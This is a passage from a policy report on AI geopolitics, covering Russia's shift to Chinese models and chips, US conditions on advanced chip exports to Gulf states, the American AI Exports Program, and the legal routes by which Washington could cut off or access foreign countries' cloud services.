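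Many Russian customers use foreign models directly. Yandex's models processed 54% of tokens on its platform for business customers in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%. These figures come from Yandex and exclude foreign chatbots used through a browser. On a rival platform, MWS Cloud, use of Chinese models in those six months was 11 times as high as in all of 2025. Companies in the market told Kommersant that customers chose Chinese models because they are good, cheap and easier to pay for from Russia.

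### Moscow's policy on foreign AI

President Vladimir Putin presents domestic AI as protection against another withdrawal. At a conference in Moscow on November 26, 2026, he warned against a repeat of a situation in which "a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether", as quoted in TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He also said that models trained on foreign values subtly pass those values on to millions of users, and proposed extending Russia's national AI strategy to 2036. He did not propose shutting out foreign AI. He said that employees were already using foreign models at work without permission and that bans could not stop it.

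An AI law that took effect on September 1 distinguishes "national" Russian models, which may include foreign components such as open-source software, from "sovereign" ones, whose code, architecture and infrastructure must be entirely Russian. The government has not yet issued the decree for awarding these labels. If "infrastructure" includes chips, hardly any large Russian model could qualify as sovereign. Foreign software is also hard to avoid. Russia's first officially registered AI assistant for civil servants runs on open-source tools from American developers, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg (2026).

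Russia has turned to China for hardware as well as models. Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat when Putin visited China in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Sber uses a mix of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and some Russian hardware. Huawei would have to divide its limited output between Sber and Chinese customers who are also short of chips. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* reports that the state-owned bank VTB has considered a joint AI centre in China, where Russian and Chinese specialists could test devices without importing them into Russia. But Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* describes Russian unease about relying too heavily on China.

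Russia also wants to sell AI abroad, though so far it has mostly made offers and plans. Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in a Reuters interview relayed by Dnes.bg that the bank offers to build sovereign models for friendly countries in the Global South, trained on local material and suited to local traditions. He admitted that at first they would be less capable in some areas than models from Anthropic or DeepSeek. Putin announced an AI alliance with partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies in December 2024, and later told a Eurasian Economic Forum in Kazakhstan that Russia wanted to work with other countries on sovereign models and shared computing infrastructure. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment, has also spoken of Chinese and American interest in joint data centres, but Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports no agreement.

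### Slower development

The clearest sign that the withdrawal slowed Russian AI is the success of Nebius, a company that left Russia. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, set it up in the Netherlands. By June 2025 Nebius had a supercomputer with a peak speed of 338 quadrillion calculations per second, more than 11 times that of Russia's top-ranked machine, according to The Moscow Times (2025). It later signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply AI compute to Microsoft. Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that no company based in Russia could have won such a contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because customers would fear that Russian agencies could demand their data.

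Other problems besides sanctions also hold Russia back. Kiselev mainly blames weak property rights and courts, and notes that Russia's research spending has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010. Within a month of the invasion, 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left, according to Fortune (2022). In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs may take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Money is short as well. The Russian technology investor Stepan Gershuni told the *New York Times* that a serious rival to the leading models could cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026).

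The withdrawal probably hurt Russia most by making advanced chips scarce and expensive, which limits the size of the models it can train. It also ended production of Russia's own processors in Taiwan. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia chips, Russia would probably not have a leading AI developer, because it would still lack the money and many of the engineers. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, credits sanctions with making Russia self-reliant, citing GigaChat and YandexGPT. Both are real achievements, but the companies behind them are not self-reliant, because they run on foreign chips and get much of their AI from Chinese models.

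### Continued use, and little demand abroad

Russians kept using AI, including American AI, after the withdrawal, but they lost official access to the best closed models, along with cloud accounts and technical support. They replaced much of this with open-weight models on servers in Russia, which no American company can switch off. The Russia Program points out that Washington also lost influence. In 2022 Washington could threaten Russian companies that depended on American software, but it has no such leverage over companies that have moved to Chinese models.

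Few people outside Russia use Russian AI, more because demand is weak than because of American pressure. Anyone can download GigaChat 4, and American law does little to stop a Brazilian company from running it. Z.ai's models have spread widely even though the US government put the company on the Entity List. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the Russian market, especially its state sector.

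Sanctions may still have weakened demand indirectly. A chip shortage makes it harder for Sber to build a model that can compete with Qwen, or to run one for customers abroad. Vedyakhin said that foreign partners lack the specialists to adapt GigaChat themselves. Sber could do this for them, but US financial sanctions on the bank make paying it risky for any company that does business in dollars.

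### Why China is a different case

Russia coped partly by turning to China. Chinese developers supplied at least a third of the tokens on Yandex's platform, and Sber now wants Chinese chips. China has no larger partner to turn to, but it needs one far less because it has about 10% of the world's AI compute, several large cloud companies, and developers whose models trail the best American ones by months. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories can make, whereas Russia lost its only manufacturer of modern processors when TSMC stopped supplying it.

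The politics of withdrawing from China would also differ. Russia's invasion of Ukraine united the United States, the EU and Taiwan against it, and Russia was a small market for companies such as Nvidia. Leaving China would cost American and allied companies much more, and their governments have no comparable reason to act together. China could also retaliate by restricting minerals that those companies need, as it did in 2025. SMIC refused to make chips for Russia because it feared American sanctions, but it already makes chips for Huawei despite American restrictions.

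## Conditions attached to American technology abroad

Russia lost American technology because the suppliers left. Elsewhere the US government offers the technology with conditions. A country that wants Nvidia chips may have to promise to keep Chinese equipment away from them, turn down certain customers and admit auditors. If it keeps the promise, Chinese suppliers lose business there because the country's own officials and companies exclude them.

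### What each side trades

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, and a buyer that wants a very large number of advanced chips has no comparable supplier. The US government can also offer quick licence decisions, federal loans or diplomatic help, and American cloud companies can bring data centres and customers. Some conditions concern equipment, such as Huawei servers on the same network, or customers, such as Chinese companies that want to rent the chips. Others concern security, including who may enter the building, who may log in, and who checks compliance.

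American officials cannot easily take chips back from a buyer that breaks its promise, but they can refuse the next delivery. The strength of that threat depends on how quickly chips improve. Suppose a country receives one batch a year. If every batch is equally powerful, the second makes up half of the country's compute and the fifth makes up only a fifth, so withholding a new batch matters less each year. If each batch is twice as powerful as the one before, the newest always makes up more than half. Rapid progress in chips therefore keeps the threat strong, provided the buyer cannot get similar chips elsewhere.

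### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has taken this bargain furthest, mainly through the Abu Dhabi company G42. G42 used to rely partly on Chinese suppliers, which worried American officials. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership, backed by what the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls a first-of-its-kind Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

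That agreement led G42 to design its "regulated technology environment", according to Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit, Core42. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he says one part guards against people moving the chips elsewhere and another controls access to the systems.

The American and Emirati governments made their own deal during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026, and Emirati investment in American digital infrastructure. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* promised regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by both governments. But some American officials thought the accord lacked detailed security conditions, according to Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to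 UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The plan had grown to include as many as 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and most of the rest for American cloud companies.

In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If each counts as one B300 under BIS's measure, that is about 119,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 20 times T1's estimate for all data centres in Russia. The ambassador announced the first deliveries in May 2026, a year after the deal.

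At a working group meeting on March 26, 2026, American officials tried to reassure the UAE that the supply would last, calling their commitments "ironclad", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The commitments included continued access to chips, but "with demonstrable security compliance", as a statement carried by UAE Preferred put it. The assurance included no mention of models, and when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, users in the UAE lost it along with everybody else.

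On July 10 BIS went further and moved the UAE into the group of America's closest export-control partners. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence for advanced chips unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list contains Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

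Only the approvals for G42 and Core42 have an end date, April 6, 2027. BIS could let them lapse without disturbing Microsoft's or OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi. To keep their status past that date, the two companies must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause. The clause could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake, which G42 has held exploratory talks about. Political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to keep the approvals without restructuring.

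The clause could change the bargain. The US government now needs G42's promises because G42 is foreign. If G42 became an American company, the government could give it orders directly, as it can Microsoft, including orders about data centres in third countries.

### What the UAE paid

Besides offering Washington distance from China, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and during the war with Iran it carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. A *Wall Street Journal* story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, presents the July rule as a reward for that help. BIS itself mentioned the UAE's part in the war when it explained the rule.

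The story also reports that days before Trump's second inauguration, investors including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE national security adviser who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies any conflict.

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got for relaxing the controls. This matters for excluding foreign AI as well as for ethics, because the more an ally can offer in military help or investment, the less Washington needs to insist that it remove Chinese technology.

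The UAE has kept its other ties with China. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* that the 2025 deal "doesn't mean abandoning China". He expected the UAE to follow American standards for compute, cloud services and chips while continuing to trade with China. In 2026 the Emirati ambassador went further, saying the country was "all-in on American tech" and not hedging. But the UAE's K2 Think model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and conditions on hardware do not prevent that.

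### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received the same approval as G42 on the same day, for up to 35,000 chips. The approval went to one company, so it did not by itself require Saudi Arabia to give up its investment in the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Qatar's deal is newer and larger. On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out plans for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the rest are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. QAI's share is a third, compared with the fifth planned for G42. The terms cover entry to the sites, remote access and checks on customers' identity, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department says its earlier deals in the region also have rigorous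 security requirements. The announced terms limit who can use the chips but include nothing about which models run on them.

In an October 2025 trade agreement that also set American tariffs on its goods, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and stop its companies from undermining them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate, which removed much of its reason for the concession. The promise also did not get Malaysia easy access to chips, because BIS's November rule put it among the five countries where advanced chips need a licence whatever their use.

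### Pax Silica

The State Department has also sought commitments from a group of countries at once through Pax Silica, an initiative begun in 2025 to make partners less dependent on rival nations for chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. The UAE joined in January 2026. Qatar was already a member, but Saudi Arabia was not, Reuters reported in *UAE bolsters economic ties with US by joining AI supply chain program*.

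On November 15, members signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the declaration identifies the technologies that participants consider sensitive and states that protecting them is a shared task. It describes the danger of hostile actors stealing or buying these technologies, so a member could honour these terms and still let its hospitals use DeepSeek.

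Membership also doesn't exempt a country from American controls. Singapore took part in the San Francisco ceremony, and a day later it appeared beside Malaysia on BIS's list of places where chips may be diverted.

### A draft rule for every large buyer

In early 2026 officials considered turning the Gulf bargain into a general rule. A draft that became public in March would have required foreign countries to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees before importing 200,000 or more advanced chips. The Commerce Department withdrew it the same month. In July BIS was still enforcing its worldwide licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in places such as China.

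Under a general rule, every buyer would have known the conditions in advance. Separate deals let Washington adjust the conditions for each country, but they take time. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), American officials spent a year of intensive high-level work on the UAE agreements. IFP doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries at once.

### The American AI Exports Program

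In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning complete systems from chips to applications. One aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The program is now officially called the American SI Exports Program, because the White House requires the government to call AI "super intelligence".

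Companies apply as consortia to have their packages listed, and an American company must lead each consortium. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) defined five layers that every package must cover and limited who could supply them. The limits refer to "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China and Russia.

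| Layer | Main limits on suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware, including chips, servers and cloud services | American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value; the consortium must disclose products from countries of concern |
| Data pipelines and labelling | No consortium member from a country of concern |
| Models | Owner at least 51% American, unless an American-owned company adapts and supports a foreign open-weight model; no open-weight models from countries of concern |
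| Security | No consortium member from a country of concern |
| Applications | No consortium member from a country of concern |

Subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern are also barred. The department can exempt a "national champion" in that company's home country, so a package for France could use a French company's model. It is less clear how the limits apply to American products built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's coding model, which is based on Kimi.

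The department was due to invite proposals by October 2025 but did not open applications to the programme until April 1, 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as sometimes confused. The department had received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). It had planned to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so even the last complete application should have had an answer by late September. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16.

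Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake are among the 19 companies that lead them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Several companies lead more than one.

American commercial diplomats will present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies. The consortia get introductions to officials, faster handling of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders, but selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

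On November 30 the department opened a second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires, and they get the same kinds of support, as ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* explains.

### No duty to exclude Chinese AI

The programme's published terms place limits on sellers but do not require buyers to exclude Chinese AI. The call for proposals allows for customers who buy only some of a package's layers, so a ministry could buy the American chips and run Qwen on them. A company could write exclusivity into its contract, and BIS could put conditions on a chip licence, but the programme requires neither.

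A package can still make Chinese AI less attractive. IFP argues that American-run cloud services do this better than hardware sales, because a Chinese competitor then has to match the platform and applications as well as the chips. When a country buys only the hardware, Chinese companies can run their own software on it. Customers who already have an American cloud contract have less reason to look elsewhere. But many of these cloud companies also offer Chinese open-weight models.

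### Competing on price

Selected applicants do not automatically get a discount. Applicants could ask for loans, guarantees or investment, but other agencies decide whether to provide them. According to IFP, the two likely lenders, the US International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, can provide about $305 billion over six years. That is about $51 billion a year, less than 8% of the $650 billion that IFP expects the American hyperscalers to invest in AI in 2026. The money must also fund other work, and the Export-Import Bank has signalled that up to $100 billion of it may go to energy and critical minerals.

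American packages should compete well for large data centres, because Chinese companies have few chips to spare for export. They are weaker where a customer needs only a modest model for routine work, because that customer can download a Chinese model for free and run it on a small server. A loan guarantee for a data centre does not make the American package more attractive to such a customer, but a cheap American model such as GPT-5.4 mini might.

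### Checking the promises

The UAE's record shows how hard it is to determine whether a buyer has kept its word, even though auditors can count chips and inspect a server room for Huawei equipment. In 2025 Commerce Department staff advised against easing controls on the country, according to the Russian portal Mail.ru's summary of a Politico report. They warned that G42 still used Huawei's equipment and services and relied on insecure systems that outsiders might access. Senior officials reportedly ignored the advice. The report does not show that Chinese companies used G42's American chips, but it suggests that the promised removal of Chinese equipment was incomplete well over a year after the Microsoft deal.

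Al Kaissi rejects the idea that easier access will weaken security, and says the company will keep the system it designed with American advice. The UAE has also gone further than most buyers in offering to let American officials see how its clusters are used. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let American policymakers see that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly (The National, 2026). By the March meeting, the two sides said only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" it.

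Such a system could show who logs in and how much compute they use, but it would reveal much less about what they run. To reassure countries that worry about American surveillance, IFP recommends confidential computing, which hides a customer's model as well as its data. A buyer using it cannot easily prove to Washington that it has kept Chinese models off the machines.

### Smaller and poorer countries

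A complete package suits a country with plenty of electricity, money and demand. Many countries lack at least one of these, and some governments with large ambitions for AI have not worked out what they would use it for. IFP cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, with five times the capacity planned for the first year of the Abu Dhabi campus, which has reportedly stalled. IFP recommends smaller offers, because China may be able to win such markets by bundling a modest number of chips with other infrastructure.

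The route opened in November partly addresses that criticism, because a hospital network that needs only a cloud service and one application no longer has to find a supplier of all five layers. But the route starts from a specific deal, so it helps least where customers have not yet decided what they want.

IFP proposes spending the programme's limited money on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and leaving the Gulf and Europe to the companies. But in the week the department named its first consortia, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia. Faster licensing is now more valuable to sellers in those countries, but only because the same department has just made licences necessary.

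### Deals that companies would make anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme to serve American strategy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, which leads one of the programme's 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'*), so diplomats may change little by helping it win another contract in one of them.

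The administration argues that America's lead in AI depends on exporting American AI to allies, as Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Soliman makes the related argument in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the Gulf approvals are a template that could draw other emerging markets away from Chinese technology.

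Despite its criticisms, IFP thinks modest help can decide a close contest, for instance by insuring a lender against war or expropriation. It reports that each dollar the US Trade and Development Agency spent in the 2024 fiscal year generated $231 in American exports. Some of those exports might have happened without the agency, so the figure cannot settle the argument with Winter-Levy and Tawil.

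IFP wants the government to track how soon new data centres open, how heavily customers use them and whether those customers renew their contracts. To learn whether the programme keeps rivals out, officials would also have to record which Chinese offers each buyer considered and which Chinese models it kept using.

IFP prefers American-run cloud services partly because the provider can see patterns of use and revoke access if necessary. This approach is harder to promote abroad than in Washington because the governments IFP wants to attract are looking for ways to avoid that kind of dependence.

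## Switching off a dependent country's services

If a country's ministries, hospitals and banks run on American cloud services, the US government can make the provider stop serving them (a *cutoff*, or kill switch) or hand over their data (*compelled access*). *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) separates the two because they rest on different laws and need different defences. They correspond to the chokepoint and panopticon effects that Farrell and Newman described in banking. The cutoff matters more for shutting out Chinese AI. Washington could threaten a country with one unless it banned Chinese models, but the cutoffs on record had other purposes.

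### From a government order to a closed account

The usual route is sanctions:

1. The president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and signs an order describing whom the government may sanction.
2. The State or Treasury Department names a person or organisation under that order, and the Treasury adds the name to a public list.
3. American companies may no longer supply the listed party with money, goods or services. The ban extends to organisations that listed parties own by half or more.
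4. Cloud companies check their customers against the list and close the accounts they find.

US officials do not have to contact a provider to get it to cut off a sanctioned customer, because a company that keeps serving a listed party risks severe civil and criminal penalties, as Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) explains. A sanctions order also overrides any contract that promised the customer continued service. The Treasury can allow time for an orderly exit. In August 2025, its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) gave companies 30 days to wind down dealings with a group of newly listed people.

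Foreign companies have no such automatic duty, but the US government can still punish them. A Dutch software firm could be liable for paying a listed party through an American bank, because the payment would cause the bank to break the rules. The government can also add the firm to the list for giving the party material or technological support.

The other route is an export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which bars the provider from serving certain customers without a licence. Sanctions cover services directly, so they avoid the legal dispute over whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

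The government might not need either power. Rudolph (2025), in *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How*, suggests that a president could threaten a provider's federal contracts until it dropped a foreign customer. Rudolph, who once ran the cybersecurity unit of the White House budget office, expects providers would sue. They would have a harder time challenging sanctions, since most lawsuits over emergency economic powers have failed. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but blocking dealings with a named party is a much more established use of those powers.

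A customer would lose some services at once and others gradually. In Desmarais's *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*, a researcher cites a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would keep working for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences expired.

| What the provider withholds | When the customer feels it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
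| Access to a closed model | Within hours | Models whose weights the customer holds |
| Accounts for email, files and cloud servers | As soon as the provider disables them | Copies the customer keeps elsewhere |
| Licences that need renewing | Within about 30 days, by the Swedish estimate | Software that needs no renewal |
| Updates and repairs | Gradually, as faults and security holes accumulate | Software already installed |

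### The International Criminal Court

The best-documented case began in February 2025, when the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted for the court. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged being in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial that June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

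In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward went further and told British MPs that disconnecting Khan "was the ICC's decision", according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own IT service decides which MPs have working email. Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. By then, Chavez notes, reporting had indicated that Microsoft warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service entirely.

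If that reporting is right, both of Microsoft's early statements could be literally true, since the court may have switched off the account itself and kept its service. But the court acted under a threat to all of its staff's email. The sanction named one man, and a supplier worried about penalties turned it into a risk for the whole institution. The case does not show that Washington asked the supplier to do so.

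The United States later sanctioned more of the International Criminal Court's staff, including its president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026 (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, 2026). According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), Dutch and Canadian banks cancelled credit cards held by Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, and she began losing access to Amazon and Google services.

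On October 9, 2026, Washington sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to cripple its ability to operate, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reported that the measures cut it off from American technology companies, with six months to wind down. A licence issued the same day for rent, salaries and most ordinary contracts expires on April 7, 2027. But another allows telecommunications, business software, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services with no end date, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. That licence does not cover the officials whom Washington has sanctioned individually.

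Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the second licence was meant to avoid strengthening Europe's movement for digital independence. That is plausible, and it suggests that American cloud companies' interests limit how far Washington will go. But the Treasury can withdraw the licence. The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), suggested that the American government may see the court as a pilot for pressure on other institutions.

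### Other cutoffs

European ownership did not protect Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites and email for activists. In August 2026 the State Department listed it as a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy had made no such finding. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License* (2026) included a licence for winding down dealings with it, but the collective immediately lost its PayPal account, internet domain and Italian bank account, and within days it announced that it was closing. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that banks outside American jurisdiction react this way because they can lose access to the US banking system if they ignore sanctions.

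A government can also withdraw a service without sanctioning anyone. In early 2025, after President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarreled in public, Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and the American company Maxar temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images. Being a US partner gave Ukraine limited protection, even while it was at war.

Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it. SpaceX needed no government order to do this, because it ran the service and set its terms. A promise by Washington never to cut off an ally would not have helped Ukraine, though a second supplier would have.

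The pressure can also come from another government. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company, though neither India nor the United States had. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An American provider may therefore apply the rules of any large market where it does business, sometimes more broadly than they require.

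### Compelled access

In ordinary criminal investigations, prosecutors use the CLOUD Act of 2018. They serve a warrant or other court order on an American provider, which must produce the data it controls even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order, but a separate order may forbid it from telling the customer.

For foreign intelligence, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel providers to help monitor foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures, but the government doesn't need a warrant for each target. The provider's help is secret. Congress let the authority lapse in June 2026 during a dispute over renewing it, but the government can continue collecting under existing approvals into 2027. Agencies can also tap networks abroad under a presidential order, without any provider's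 help.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish transparency reports on the demands for data they receive. Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over a European business customer's content. The reports are much less useful for judging how often this happens, because US law lets companies report national-security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay, and they can count sealed orders but not describe them. Providers resist some demands. Google challenged sealed orders for business customers' data in a federal appeals court, arguing that the orders violated its freedom of speech.

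Compelled access does not directly keep a Chinese model out of a country. It could help American officials find out who uses one, but its main effect on the competition with China is to give foreign governments another reason to leave American clouds. A government that moved to a Chinese provider would be exposed to Chinese law instead.

### European defence clouds

The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, published a study in April 2026 of how far defence ministries in the 27 EU members and the United Kingdom depend on American cloud companies. Its researchers searched procurement notices for contracts worth more than €143,000, and defence websites for the word "cloud" and the names of Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They also used national media, according to Dawn (2026).

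| Rating | Countries | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 16, including Germany, Poland and the UK | Direct use of American providers, on systems that might not work if cut off |
| Medium risk | 7, including France, Italy and the Netherlands | European contractors that build on American technology |
| Lower risk | Austria | A move to open-source software |
| No rating | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden | Too little public information |

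Twenty-three of the 28 countries rely on American technology, and the researchers could not rate four of the other five. Microsoft's systems are the most common and are used in 19 countries. The institute calls its count conservative because many defence contracts are classified and a European contractor may not disclose whose cloud it uses.

The ratings measure a country's dependence better than the harm a cutoff would cause. A notice naming Microsoft may concern office software, and losing that would be disruptive but would not ground aircraft. Public documents seldom show whether a ministry has a backup or how long it could manage without the service.

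The study also warns that isolation is not a complete answer. An *air-gapped* system has no connection to the provider's global network, so nobody can switch it off remotely, but it still needs updates and maintenance from the American company. Sawers (2026), in *Europe’s armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds*, quotes the institute's conclusion that sanctions could put the system's long-term reliability and safety at risk. For an army, that is still far better than losing its systems overnight.

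### What sovereign clouds protect

American providers sell *sovereign clouds*, services designed to limit foreign control, partly to keep customers who worry about these powers. These services combine several safeguards, most of which help against only one of the two powers.

| Safeguard | Against a cutoff | Against compelled access |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff and subsidiary | Slows an order and makes it harder to hide | Weak while an American parent owns the service |
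| Cloud run by a local partner | Continues until it needs American updates or support | Stronger, because the operator is not American |
| Copy of the code held abroad | Lets others maintain the software | No help |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | No help | Protects stored data, but not data in use |
| Confidential computing | No help | Protects data while a program uses them |
| Air-gapped system | Keeps running, but ages | Keeps data out of the provider's reach |

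Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, and staff who live in the EU run it separately from Amazon's other regions. In France, the defence company Thales has a majority stake in S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and French companies run a similar one, Bleu, on Microsoft's. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) consider the French arrangement a stronger legal protection than Amazon's. They also note that sovereign versions cost more and are harder to operate.

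Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop service. The copy could help if a whole country were cut off, but it would help less if Washington sanctioned a single customer, because a partner that served that customer might be sanctioned too. The partner would also need engineers who could maintain a very large body of unfamiliar software.

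Encryption limits the other American power, which is to obtain a country's data. If a German ministry stores encrypted files with Microsoft and keeps the keys in its own building, Microsoft can supply only scrambled data when an American court orders it to produce the files. But when the ministry asks an AI model on Microsoft's servers to summarise a file, the server has to decrypt it. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by isolating the work inside the chip, though Chavez considers it incomplete, especially for training large models. Encryption also generally does not hide who wrote to whom, and when.

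Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest any order to suspend their European services. Contesting an order can delay a suspension, but Meinhardt and colleagues see the promise as an admission that the services are still subject to US control. Cori Crider, the head of the Future of Technology Institute, calls the products "sovereign-washing" because sanctions would stop their updates. Her criticism applies more to a cutoff than to compelled access to data, which is harder when the provider never had the encryption key.

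AI models and chips are now also labelled sovereign. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 national partnerships under OpenAI's programme for governments, some of which would run its models in local data centres. Customers still cannot inspect or retrain those models, and hosting a closed model locally does not give them the right to keep it. Nvidia has helped set up what it calls AI factories in at least 25 countries, often with the national telephone company as operator. If Washington turned against one of these countries, the operator could keep running open-weight models on its existing chips, but it might not get replacement chips.

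### Whether Washington could use a cutoff against an ally

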